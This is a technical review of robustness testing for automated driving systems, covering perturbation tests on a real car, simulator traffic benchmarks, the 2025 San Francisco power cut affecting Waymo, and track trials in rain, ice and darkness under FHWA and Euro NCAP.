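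The fast fog takes under two milliseconds per sweep on average, but it is much harsher than the nuScenes-C fog it replaces. Averaged over the fog levels, the lidar system kept 95% of its original detections in the nuScenes-C fog and 77% in the fast fog. At the worst level of the fast fog, it kept only 52%. The paper counts this harshness as an advantage, on the grounds that a test is more effective if it provokes more failures. However, a collision in the fast fog is weak evidence that the car would have collided in the more detailed nuScenes-C fog.

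### Camera failures on the street

Of the 36 camera perturbations used in live driving, 21 still let the car finish at level 5, and the other 15 each caused at least one failure. The table lists eleven of them. The steering error is the typical difference, at the worst level, between the network's steering on the altered recording and on the original. It is the square root of the paper's mean squared error, converted to degrees at the steering wheel.

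| Perturbation | Steering error on recorded data | Result in live driving |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Erratic steering at the start, levels 2 to 5 |
| Frost | 93° | Oversteer at level 2, collision at levels 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 86° | Understeer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 79° | Finished at level 5 |
| Darkness | 70° | Understeer at level 5 |
| Stretched contrast | 65° | Finished at level 5 |
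| Image compression | 49° | Oversteer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 43° | Finished at level 5 |
| Glass blur | 41° | Oversteer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteer at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 18° | Collision at level 5 |

An erratic start means the steering swung so violently that the drive could not begin. Understeer and oversteer mean steering too little or too much in a curve. The paper defines a collision as contact with a fixed obstacle such as a parked car, although on a public street someone in the car presumably intervened before most of these contacts.

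The perturbations with the largest errors on the recording also caused trouble on the street, but for those with smaller errors, the recording was a poor predictor. Glass blur and snow produced almost the same error on the recording, yet the car finished the route in full-strength snow and failed at three levels of glass blur. The high-pass filter, which removes smooth areas and leaves fine detail, caused little error on the recording, but on the street the car collided after covering 96% of the route. Raindrops and stretched contrast produced much larger errors on the recording than pixelation did, but they did not stop the car.

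The two snow effects also gave opposite results. The "snow" filter was harmless at its highest level, while the "snowflakes" filter at level 2 stopped the car from setting off. A manufacturer that reported a pass "in artificial snow" would have to name the filter it used.

Simulation would not have reliably predicted how the real car behaved. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested an earlier version of the library on DAVE-2 networks in two driving simulators. With the snow filter, the virtual car finished 30% of its drives in the first simulator and 96% in the second. With false colours, it finished 24% and 82%. The second simulator was closer to the real street result for snow, but the first was closer for false colours, which led to collisions on the street at the three highest levels. The networks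 were trained separately for each setting, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

*A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a small model vehicle to compare simulation, real driving and mixtures of the two. According to Stocco's summary in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), end-to-end systems failed in simulation on tasks they managed in reality, while modular systems did the reverse.

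### How small steering errors build up

An error of 18 degrees at the steering wheel turns the front wheels of an ordinary car by little more than one degree. On a recording the error ends there, but on the street the car begins to follow a slightly wrong curve. Its sideways error is roughly

y = δs² / 2L

where δ is the error in the angle of the front wheels in radians, *s* is the distance driven and *L* is the distance between the axles. With δ = 0.021 and *L* = 2.8 metres, the car is about 40 centimetres off after 10 metres and 1.5 metres off after 20. At 20 km/h that takes less than four seconds, and 1.5 metres is enough to reach a parked car.

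This happens only if the error keeps the same direction. If the steering is 18 degrees too far left in one image and 18 degrees too far right in the next, the errors largely cancel and the car wobbles along the correct path. The mean squared error is the same whether the direction stays constant or alternates, because squaring removes the sign. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that two driving models with the same prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive.

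The network's response to the new position then determines whether the error keeps growing. If the network steers back more strongly the further the car is from its line, a constant error produces a constant offset, and the car can drive the whole street half a metre too far to one side. If the view from the wrong position differs too much from the training images, the correction may be too weak or go the wrong way. Human drivers rarely head towards parked cars, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of steering out of that position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure recovery.

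Small speed errors can also build up. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. In a four-second open-loop test, it loses about 2% of its progress score. On a long simulated route, it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall further behind and eventually run out of time.

### Lidar failures and brief gaps in detection

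The lidar system did worse. At the strongest level, it finished under only four of the 20 perturbations that were fast enough for live driving, and most failures were collisions. Six perturbations caused failures at all three levels: the fast fog, the fast rain, a misalignment of the sensor data and three kinds of noise in the positions of points. The paper's text and its table of results number the lidar levels in opposite directions, so these six are the only clear evidence that weak perturbations can cause failures.

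The score on recorded data was the share of the original boxes that the system still found after the perturbation. The three kinds of noise were mild by this measure, and the system still found 94% to 97% of the boxes on average. It found only 74% after a perturbation that thinned out the whole point cloud, yet the car finished the route with that perturbation at its strongest level.

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the failures to brief gaps in detection. During the live drives, parked cars briefly disappeared from the system's output, which could keep the planner from settling on a path. In the drives that finished, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres. At five sweeps a second, a 6% miss rate would still mean losing a nearby car about once every three seconds.

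Another reason may be that the score, the share of boxes kept, does not fall when the system outputs extra boxes. Noise that creates false obstacles can therefore leave it almost unchanged. Three of the four perturbations that the lidar system withstood at full strength only delete points. The choice of score can't be the whole explanation, though, because switching off some of the laser beams also deletes points and did cause collisions.

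### Do scores on recorded data predict driving?

The researchers measured the link with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the perturbations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Measure on recorded data | Measure in live driving | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: mean squared steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 |
| Camera: mean squared steering error | Unsteadiness of steering | 0.50 |
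| Camera: largest steering error | Failure rate | 0.55 |
| Lidar: share of boxes lost | Failure rate | 0.40 |
| Lidar: error in box position | Failure rate | 0.19 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from chance. The others are real but moderate, so a recording can help to decide what to try first on the road, but it is much less useful for finding the worst cases. None of the five combinations of camera perturbation and level with the largest mean squared error was among the five with the highest failure rate. This is weak evidence, though, because each combination was driven about once, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100%. Roughly three dozen combinations failed, and which five count as the worst depends largely on how one breaks the tie.

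These correlations are across different perturbations of the same system. Other researchers have tested whether recorded data can rank different systems correctly, using simulators for the closed-loop part. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 variants of a driving model. The best existing open-loop measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the driving score in simulation, while two measures designed for the purpose had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22.

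They raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. Most recorded driving is uneventful, and this weighting gives the few difficult moments more influence on the average. Using several separately trained models instead of one raised the correlation to 0.80.

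The choice of score matters at least as much in the comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues. Among seven systems, distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the driving score in simulation. Among eight systems, the NAVSIM score, which combines safety with progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it. SafeDrive had the best safety marks on recorded data but came fifth in simulation because it lost points for driving too slowly. On the 82 variants tested by Aich and colleagues, a NAVSIM-type score did less well than their own, so the 0.90 correlation may not hold for other systems and simulators.

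The choice of recordings also matters. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied and difficult scenes than nuScenes, the model with the largest path error also drove worst in simulation, but the model with the smallest path error did not drive best. For a company choosing between two good versions of its software, telling the top two apart is harder and more important than identifying the worst, and the evidence for using recorded data is weakest for that task.

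### Retraining on perturbed images

Perturbations can also be used for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen perturbation and level, and trained the camera network further on the original and altered images together. They then tested the original and retrained networks by driving the full street in real adverse conditions, three times each.

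| Real condition | Original network finished | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The paper also lists heavy cloud as a condition but gives no results for it. The five conditions in the table already account for all 30 drives.

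Each network drove only three times in each condition. If the two networks were equally good and three of the six drives in a condition succeeded, all three successes would go to the retrained network by luck one time in twenty. Over the four adverse conditions, however, the retrained network succeeded in 12 of 12 drives and the other network in 1 of 12, a difference that luck cannot plausibly explain. The retrained network is clearly better on this street, but its reliability is still uncertain, since 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

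RoboDistill lacked this kind of test, in which the training effects were artificial and the test conditions were real. Many of the training effects look nothing like weather, which suggests that variety may matter more than realism.

Two other things could explain the improvement. The retrained network had more training, and it also drove a little more accurately and smoothly in normal conditions. Giving a third network the same amount of extra training on unaltered images would show how much of the gain came from the perturbations. The training and test drives also took place on the same street. Although the seasons and parked cars differed, the network may have learned to recognise that street through dirt and glare.

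The earlier simulator study by Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on roads that were not used in training. Retraining raised the share of successful drives from 14% to 57% in simulated fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 64% to 78% in clear weather. The retraining data came from two new roads, so some of the gain probably came from training on more roads. The researchers warned that the improvement might not carry over to real driving. The Passat results are encouraging for glare, water and dirt, but they do not include real fog, falling snow or darkness.

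The drives with the original network also allow a comparison of artificial and real effects, which the paper does not make. Artificial sun glare had caused failures at three levels, and real glare caused failures in all three drives. Artificial raindrops had not stopped the car even at level 5, but with real raindrops the same network got no further than 61% of the route. The live perturbation test thus predicted the failures under glare but missed those under raindrops. The artificial test used a shorter route and a single drive, so chance may have affected the results. Real drops also bend the light from behind them and may differ from drawn ones in other ways that affect the network.

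### One street at 20 km/h

The failures were concentrated in a few places. Those caused by camera perturbations formed five clusters, including one at the start of the route and three in the middle. Most lidar failures happened early in the drive. Many different perturbations therefore led to failure at the same curve or beside the same parked cars. Some of these perturbations might have been harmless on a wider street, and others that looked harmless on this route might have caused a crash at a busy junction.

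Low speed made the task easier. At 50 km/h the car would travel two and a half times as far in the same time, and its sideways error would be about six times as large, because that error grows with the square of the distance. The researchers also used a very simple network, which steers from one camera image at a time. A larger model that uses several cameras and earlier images might not react to a pattern that makes this one steer wrongly, but it might have other weaknesses.

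The small number of repeats would be the easiest limitation to fix. Driving the whole street takes about 80 seconds at 20 km/h, so ten drives with the high-pass filter would take less than 15 minutes, not counting the trips back to the start. They would show whether the collision after 96% of the route was a regular failure or bad luck.

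## Driving in empty, normal and dense traffic

The Passat experiment took place on a street without junctions, so it showed little about how the software handles moving traffic. In a simulator, engineers can keep the route and weather the same and change only the traffic.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, a closed-loop benchmark built in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. NoCrash is old for the field, but unlike many newer benchmarks, it varies traffic, weather and location separately.

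### Traffic, weather and an unfamiliar town

The car drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision above a set force. Running a red light does not count as a failure unless it leads to a crash. A later paper that uses the benchmark, *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023), lists 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians for dense traffic.

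The best system in the 2019 tests was CILRS, an end-to-end model that receives one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". It learned by behaviour cloning, which means imitating another driver, in this case a program that was given the exact position of everything in the simulator. It trained on ten hours of driving in one town and four kinds of weather. The table gives its success rates under those conditions, in a second town and in two new kinds of weather.

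| Conditions | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known town and weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New weather | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| New town | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| New town and weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

Dense traffic lowered the success rate far more than new weather did. In known conditions, dense traffic lowered it by 55 percentage points, while new weather lowered it by one point on empty roads and not at all in dense traffic. However, the weather test was mild, because the new conditions were soft rain and a wet road, both at sunset, and the training drives had already included heavy rain and a clear sunset. Fog or darkness might have lowered the success rate much more.

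The effects of dense traffic and new conditions compound in some combinations but not others. If they were independent, the success rate in dense traffic would be the same share of the empty-road rate in every row of the table. That share is 43% in known conditions (42 / 97), 49% in new weather, 35% in the new town and 27% when both the town and weather are new. New weather alone therefore did not make dense traffic any harder, but the new town did. With independent effects, the success rate in dense traffic when both are new would be about 39% instead of 24%, a gap well above the standard deviation of 8 points between repeated runs.

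Oddly, on empty roads in the new town, the success rate was lower in familiar weather (66%) than in new weather (90%). Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work found similar reversals, but they do not explain them.

### Crashes, and cars that never restart

In dense traffic under known conditions, 24% of drives ended with the car hitting a pedestrian, 18% a vehicle and 13% something else. When the town and weather were both new, the share hitting a vehicle rose to 37%. Codevilla and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning does not directly capture how several road users affect one another. They also blame the training data, which mostly shows simple driving. The network also reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in the data.

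Another fault made the car stop and never move off again. In almost every training image of a car waiting at a red light, the car is stationary and the program that the network imitates is not pressing the accelerator. The network can learn not to accelerate because the speed is zero, rather than because the light is red. Once the car stops for any reason, a network that has learned this will keep it stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

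Cars failed to restart less often when the network was also trained to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In known conditions, this training raised success in dense traffic from 28% to 42%, but some cars still failed to restart.

More training data made the problem worse. Training on 100 hours of driving instead of ten lowered the success rate on empty roads in the new town and weather from about 90% to 55%, and raised the share of drives that ran out of time from 4% to 42%. In known conditions, the two versions scored within a point of each other on empty roads and in dense traffic, so a company that tested only those cases would not have seen that the extra data had done harm.

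Training on recordings can hide another weakness, which appears when the model has to keep replanning. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares two models at a dense junction in Frankfurt, one trained open-loop and the other closed-loop. When each model planned once and followed that plan for six seconds, both collided in at most about 1.4% of runs. When they replanned every half second, as a real car has to, the open-loop model collided in 14.0% of runs and the closed-loop model in 5.8%.

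### Copies trained from different random starts

Training a network begins with partly random settings and presents the examples in random order. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times, changing only these random choices. Success rates varied most in dense traffic, by a reported 38%, compared with 12% in regular traffic and 4% on empty roads. These figures are for copies that started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Without that earlier training, the variation was larger at every traffic density.

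The paper does not make clear what the percentages measure. It labels them as variance but also describes them as the amount by which the success rate can change. If 38 is a variance in squared percentage points, the standard deviation is about six points, but if it is a range, two copies of the same software could differ by 38 points in success rate.

The copies also drove differently. One pressed the accelerator harder and tended to run into the vehicle in front, while another crashed less but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. A retrained version can therefore look better or worse than the old one just by chance.

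### Later scores and newer benchmarks

By 2021, dense traffic in familiar conditions was no longer a serious obstacle for the best systems. In those conditions, the camera system in *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) succeeded on 98% of drives on empty roads and 96% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it succeeded on 78% and 66%, so dense traffic lowered its success rate more in unfamiliar surroundings. Progress was uneven, and the system in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) succeeded on only 50% of drives in dense traffic, even in familiar conditions.

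In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their system the simulator's own record of where everything was, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. It completed 92% of the dense-traffic routes in the first town and 80% in the second, although it had trained in both. Most of its failures in the second town came from getting stuck or hitting other vehicles.

The benchmark itself may cause some of those blockages. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving* reports that the default dense setting always causes deadlock at junctions, and *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) adds a less crowded "busy" level for that reason. In a deadlock, even a perfect driver would run out of time. Deadlock probably doesn't explain the poor results in 2019, when only about 1% of CILRS's dense drives in known conditions timed out. But Codevilla and colleagues used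 an older version of CARLA than Lim and colleagues did, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Traffic can also hide a car's failure to stop at red lights, because the simulator's own cars stop at them and a car stuck behind has to stop as well. *SAM* (2019) uses a stricter test in which running a red light or leaving the lane counts as a failure. On this test, CILRS succeeded in the new town on 2% of drives on empty roads, 7% in regular traffic and 4% in dense traffic.

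Many newer benchmarks do not vary traffic density separately. *CLEAR* (2026) describes two that run in CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with one dangerous situation on each, such as a merge or an emergency stop, and Longest6 v2 has 36 longer routes with 5 to 21 such situations. The original Longest6 also includes heavy traffic, according to *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025). A low score on these routes does not show whether the number of cars was the cause.

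Several 2026 papers do change density, with varying success:

- *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests a system among 0, 20 and 40 other vehicles. Its success rate falls from 70% to 57% and then 33%.
- *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the density of the training traffic. At the highest density its system succeeds in 91.6% of trials, and the next best in 78.5%. Setting the density relative to training shows how a system copes with more traffic than it has practised in.
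- Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, use three levels but drive each route once per level and then pool the results, so the effect of density disappears from their figures.

### More traffic or more hostile traffic

One aggressive driver can make a street more dangerous even if traffic gets no denser. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, using 500 segments of real recorded traffic. An image generator turns each scene into camera pictures, the model responds, and the scene changes based on that response.

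Each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles follow the recording while the model drives. A prediction program then proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle, and the platform selects the one with the highest value of

score = p × c^a × e^(−bJ)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that a real driver would take the path, *c* is higher the sooner the path would lead to a collision with the tested car, *J* measures how jerky the movement is, and *a* and *b* set the weights of *c* and *J*. The result should be a dangerous but believable manoeuvre, such as cutting in or braking suddenly. In the second run, the vehicle follows that path through the same scene.

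| Model | Driving score, recorded traffic | Driving score, hostile traffic | Segments completed, recorded traffic | Segments completed, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.683 | 0.356 | 87% | 40% |
| VAD | 0.615 | 0.340 | 81% | 41% |

The driving score, which multiplies a NAVSIM-type score by the share of the route completed, fell by almost half for both models. They stayed on the road about as well as before, so the drop came mainly from collisions.

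The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. UniAD's object-detection mAP was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones. Both runs used generated images, but a model that detects objects poorly is less likely to avoid an aggressive driver. Some of the crashes may also have been unavoidable, and the experiment included no skilled driver for comparison.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second weakness by steering its hostile car towards situations in which braking or swerving could still prevent a crash. With the hostile car present and 0, 30 or 50 ordinary cars added, the collision rate stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Density can still do harm, because a rate of about 0.9 leaves little room for extra traffic to raise it, and in *DriveVLM-RL* ordinary vehicles alone halved the success rate. Testers need to vary traffic density and hostile driving separately,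 because a system that copes with a crowded street may still fail when one car cuts in.

### The San Francisco power cut

All these tests put one automated car among vehicles that follow a script or a recording. But during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, much of the trouble came from many automated cars needing help at once. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

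Waymo says in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests and a backlog, and Waymo accepts that slow responses added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

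Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo's published statements do not show how much its taxis contributed. The figure of 7,000 counts successful crossings, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that stalled and how long they waited.

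Testing a single car would miss this failure. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars share ten remote staff and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car asks once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour across all the cars, and the answers come promptly.

During a power cut, each moving car sends the staff a request every ten minutes. The staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which keeps only 200 cars moving. The other 800 stand still, each waiting about 40 minutes for an answer. A test of one car at a dark signal would record a 30-second stop and a safe crossing, however often engineers repeated it. Even a trial with 100 cars would pass, since it would use only half the staff's capacity. Real streets could be worse than this example because stalled cars block others.

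Finding the problem in advance would require simulating the whole fleet with a shared queue for help, or running a drill in which many cars send requests at once. Waymo set up its confirmation checks during early deployment and said after the outage that it was adapting them to its current size, according to the Reuters article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). In the same article, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, academics who study automated driving safety, call for extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size.

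To address this, Waymo updated its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. If the cars send fewer requests for help, the queue of requests will be shorter, but more cars will cross without a human check. The update therefore needs testing at individual junctions as well as across the fleet.

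## Test-track trials in rain, darkness and glare

Test tracks can expose a car's sensors to real water, ice and darkness, though they cannot reproduce a citywide power cut. The US Federal Highway Administration funded such trials in Ohio between 2018 and 2021. Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, began rating robustness in January 2026. Both programmes mostly cover driver assistance and emergency braking, where a human remains responsible for the driving.

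### Artificial rain and ice in 2018 and 2019

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) describes trials of three cars in March 2018 and two more in January 2019. All five were Level 2 models on sale in the United States. Every car had at least one camera, four also had radar, and none had lidar.

Nozzles beside the track simulated rain by spraying 305 metres of road, wetting each car's windscreen and front grille while the wipers ran at full speed. The description of the set-up gives no rainfall rate, so the spray is hard to compare with natural rain. For the ice tests, the testers left each car in a chamber at −9 °C for six hours, sprayed water on its sensors and left it there for another six hours. This produced a layer of ice about 6 millimetres thick.

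One test imitated a traffic jam, with the car ahead repeatedly stopping and starting. The table gives the shortest distance to that car in each run, in metres. The driver was to intervene if the distance fell below one metre.

| Car | Dry | Artificial rain | Ice on one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, camera and radar | 4.9, 5.5, 5.2 | 7.8, 7.5, 6.1 | 3.6, 3.8, 1.9 |
| B, camera only | 2.3, 1.9, 2.2 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.3 | Could not run |
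| C, camera and radar | 4.3, 4.2 | 6.3, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 1.5, 1.1, 1.3 |

In rain, cars A and C stayed further back than on a dry road, while car B came closer, and its driver had to brake in two of the three runs. Car B was evidently the camera-only car, since Neumeister and Pape describe it as relying on fewer sensors, though they do not identify the camera-only car directly.

With ice on all their sensors, the cars did not switch on the assistance, which is the right response. After the testers cleared only the camera on car A and only the radar on car C, both cars switched it on again but followed the vehicle ahead much more closely than on a dry road. Partial blockage was worrying because it left the driver with a system that appeared to work but had lost much of its safety margin.

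Rain had little effect on lane-line detection. However, the testers had marked the lane with new tape designed to stay reflective when wet, so the result may not hold for worn paint.

### Why the camera-only car did worse

In another test, each car used its cruise control to follow a vehicle travelling at 32 or 48 km/h through the spray. Car B braked hard in all six runs, apparently because it misidentified the spray as a stopped object. Neumeister and Pape count this as failing safe, since the car did not hit anything. On a busy road, though, braking that hard could cause a rear-end collision.

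Radar copes with rain better than a camera does and probably helped the other two cars, but it did not solve the problem completely. Car A lost track of the vehicle ahead for up to two seconds at a time and sped up by about 3 km/h. At the higher speed, car C sped up by almost 8 km/h.

The trial compared whole cars, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the sensors. Car B also had different software and, on a dry road, kept only about half as much distance as the others. A direct test would run the same car with its radar on and then off, using software designed for each case.

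These results come from cars of model years 2016 and 2018 and are weak evidence about today's systems. In a later test, the American Automobile Association aimed a jet of water at the windscreen in front of the cameras. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the cars hit a stationary target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and none warned that its performance had suffered. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) reports that the European Union's ROADVIEW project spent four years on automated driving in these conditions and presented its results in August 2026.

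### Wet nights and rutted snow in 2020 and 2021

The Federal Highway Administration followed up with a third phase, which tested two cars in each of two rounds, with at least seven runs per condition. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, reports the results. None of the cars relied on cameras alone, so this phase could not test the earlier finding about car B.

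In July 2020, two Level 2 cars drove at 72 km/h towards a row of barrels that directed them across a solid line into the next lane, as barrels do at roadworks. Both cars had a forward radar and steered by camera. Water trucks wetted the road between runs, and at night, lamps above the track created glare. The table shows how many runs each car completed without help.

| Condition | Car with one camera | Car with eight cameras |
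|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 0 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Daylight, 64 km/h crosswind | 0 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Daylight, wet | 0 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Night, wet, with glare | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 |

The car with one camera never detected the barrels, so weather made no difference. The car with eight cameras clearly did worse on the wet night. It detected the barrels in all nine of those runs but steered too close to them, a failure that a test measuring only detection would have missed. The night runs combined darkness, water and lamp glare, so they do not show which of the three was responsible.

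The daylight results are harder to explain. The success rate for steering around barrels was 91% with a crosswind and 44% without it, although a crosswind is unlikely to help. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. If chance was not the cause, something the testers did not control must have differed between the two sets of runs. Either way, the apparent benefit of a wet road is too small to take seriously.

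Driving was also better in bad conditions where painted lines closed a lane. On a dry road in daylight, the car with eight cameras crossed the solid line on the wrong side in all ten runs. On a wet road at night, it changed lanes correctly in all nine runs. A tester who had skipped the dry daylight runs would have concluded that the car could handle this layout.

The winter round, from January to March 2021, compared a Level 2 car that steered by camera with a Level 3 prototype that used lidar to find its position on a detailed, pre-recorded map. In snow with tyre ruts, the Level 2 car's automated steering would not switch on in any of seven runs because snow hid the lane lines. The prototype kept its lane in six of seven runs. In the other, it lost track of its position and drifted about 1.5 metres off its path, while calculating that it was more than 24 metres off.

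The prototype followed a stored path through the snow and did not need the lane lines, so its better result does not show that lidar detected them. It would lose this advantage on an unmapped road. Both cars kept their lanes in all seven runs on a ploughed road and all seven on ice.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP starts from a standard crash scenario and changes one thing. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues (2026) call each change a robustness layer. Palao and Schram work for Euro NCAP, and their paper explains that the organisation introduced the layers because some cars scored well at the exact speeds and positions in the old tests but did much worse after small changes.

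| Layer | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A person drives normally instead of a robot holding speed and line | Track test |
| Target movement | Slightly different speed, acceleration, starting position or direction | Track test |
| Target type or appearance | A lorry instead of a car, or different colours, accessories or shape | Maker's road data |
| Weather | Rain, fog, or dirt, ice or moisture | Maker's road data |
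| Low sun | Glare in daytime scenarios | Maker's road data |
| Darkness | 1 lux in scenarios normally run by day | Maker's road data, with a track test on request |
| Headlight glare | A stationary car in the next lane shines its headlights in night scenarios | Maker's road data, with a track test on request |
| Clutter and obstruction | Street furniture, extra road users or obstructing vehicles in new places | Maker's road data, with a track test on request |

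For the driver and target-movement layers, the manufacturer first predicts how its car will perform. Euro NCAP then randomly picks tests from the standard scenarios and one layer for each scenario, and runs the tests with that layer. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer, and Euro NCAP runs the scenario's remaining tests without that layer.

Euro NCAP assesses performance in bad weather using data the manufacturer collected on real roads, rather than by making fog or rain on the track. The manufacturer also describes how it collected the data and which conditions they cover. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance as long as the function stays available, so a car that brakes later in fog than in clear air can still pass. The rating does not show buyers how much later it brakes.

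The layers also count for little in the score. Crash avoidance is worth 100 points, including 60 for frontal collisions, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* (2026). About 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from the standard tests, 10% from harder versions of them, such as tests at higher speeds, and 10%, or about six points, from the layers. Weather accounts for only part of those six points. A scenario must also earn at least half of its standard points before its layers count, so that robustness cannot make up for poor basic performance.

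Before settling the rules, Euro NCAP tried many variations on four cars. In one scenario, an adult pedestrian dummy crosses from the far side of the road. The testers varied this by dressing the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, keeping its legs still, adding a second pedestrian and placing cones beside the road. Changes to how the target moved tended to impair braking more than changes to what the sensors could see. For some cars, however, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced braking. Palao and colleagues grade these effects only by the share of runs affected, so their grades do not distinguish a car that braked slightly late from one that did not brake at all.

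### A camera and a radar at night

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested how some of the layers affect the sensors themselves. They fitted one production-grade camera and one long-range radar to a saloon car, which driving robots steered towards car-shaped targets. Satellite equipment on both vehicles measured their positions to within two centimetres. The main measure was the detection rate, the share of a sensor's outputs that included the target, calculated separately for different distances.

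Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in measuring its distance and speed, but darkness hardly affected the radar. Turning the target to a different angle also reduced the camera's detection rate beyond 100 metres and increased the radar's sideways error. A car that fails Euro NCAP's tests of target direction may therefore have a perception problem, although Euro NCAP classes them as tests of decisions and control.

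Clutter had no significant effect on the camera, but traffic cones badly affected some cars. The cause may be those cars' perception software or the way they decide when to brake. Perez and colleagues also tested only one sensor of each type, so another camera might have reacted differently to the cones.

They conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting control software, without buying better sensors. That is plausible for small changes in a target's speed or position, but less so for darkness, given how badly their own camera did in the dark. Software can rely more on radar when the camera performs poorly, but this is harder with pedestrians, who return a much weaker radar echo than cars.

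The study did not cover rain, fog or the target's appearance. Perez and colleagues left out appearance because perception software is trained on real people and cars, while track tests use dummies designed to resemble them on camera and radar. If testers change a dummy's clothes and the car then fails to detect it, the car might also miss a real person dressed that way, or the new clothes might have made the dummy a poor imitation of a person. Photographs of real people in the same clothes and light would help to show which explanation is right.

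### Can testers make the same rain twice?

A small change in the wind can blow spray off the windscreen or thicken the cloud in front of the radar. To show that two runs had the same conditions, testers would need to measure the rain's rate and drop size where the car passes, or the visibility in fog. Indoor facilities make this easier, as in the sensor recordings by Sezgin and colleagues, but few are long enough for a car to approach a target at 80 km/h.

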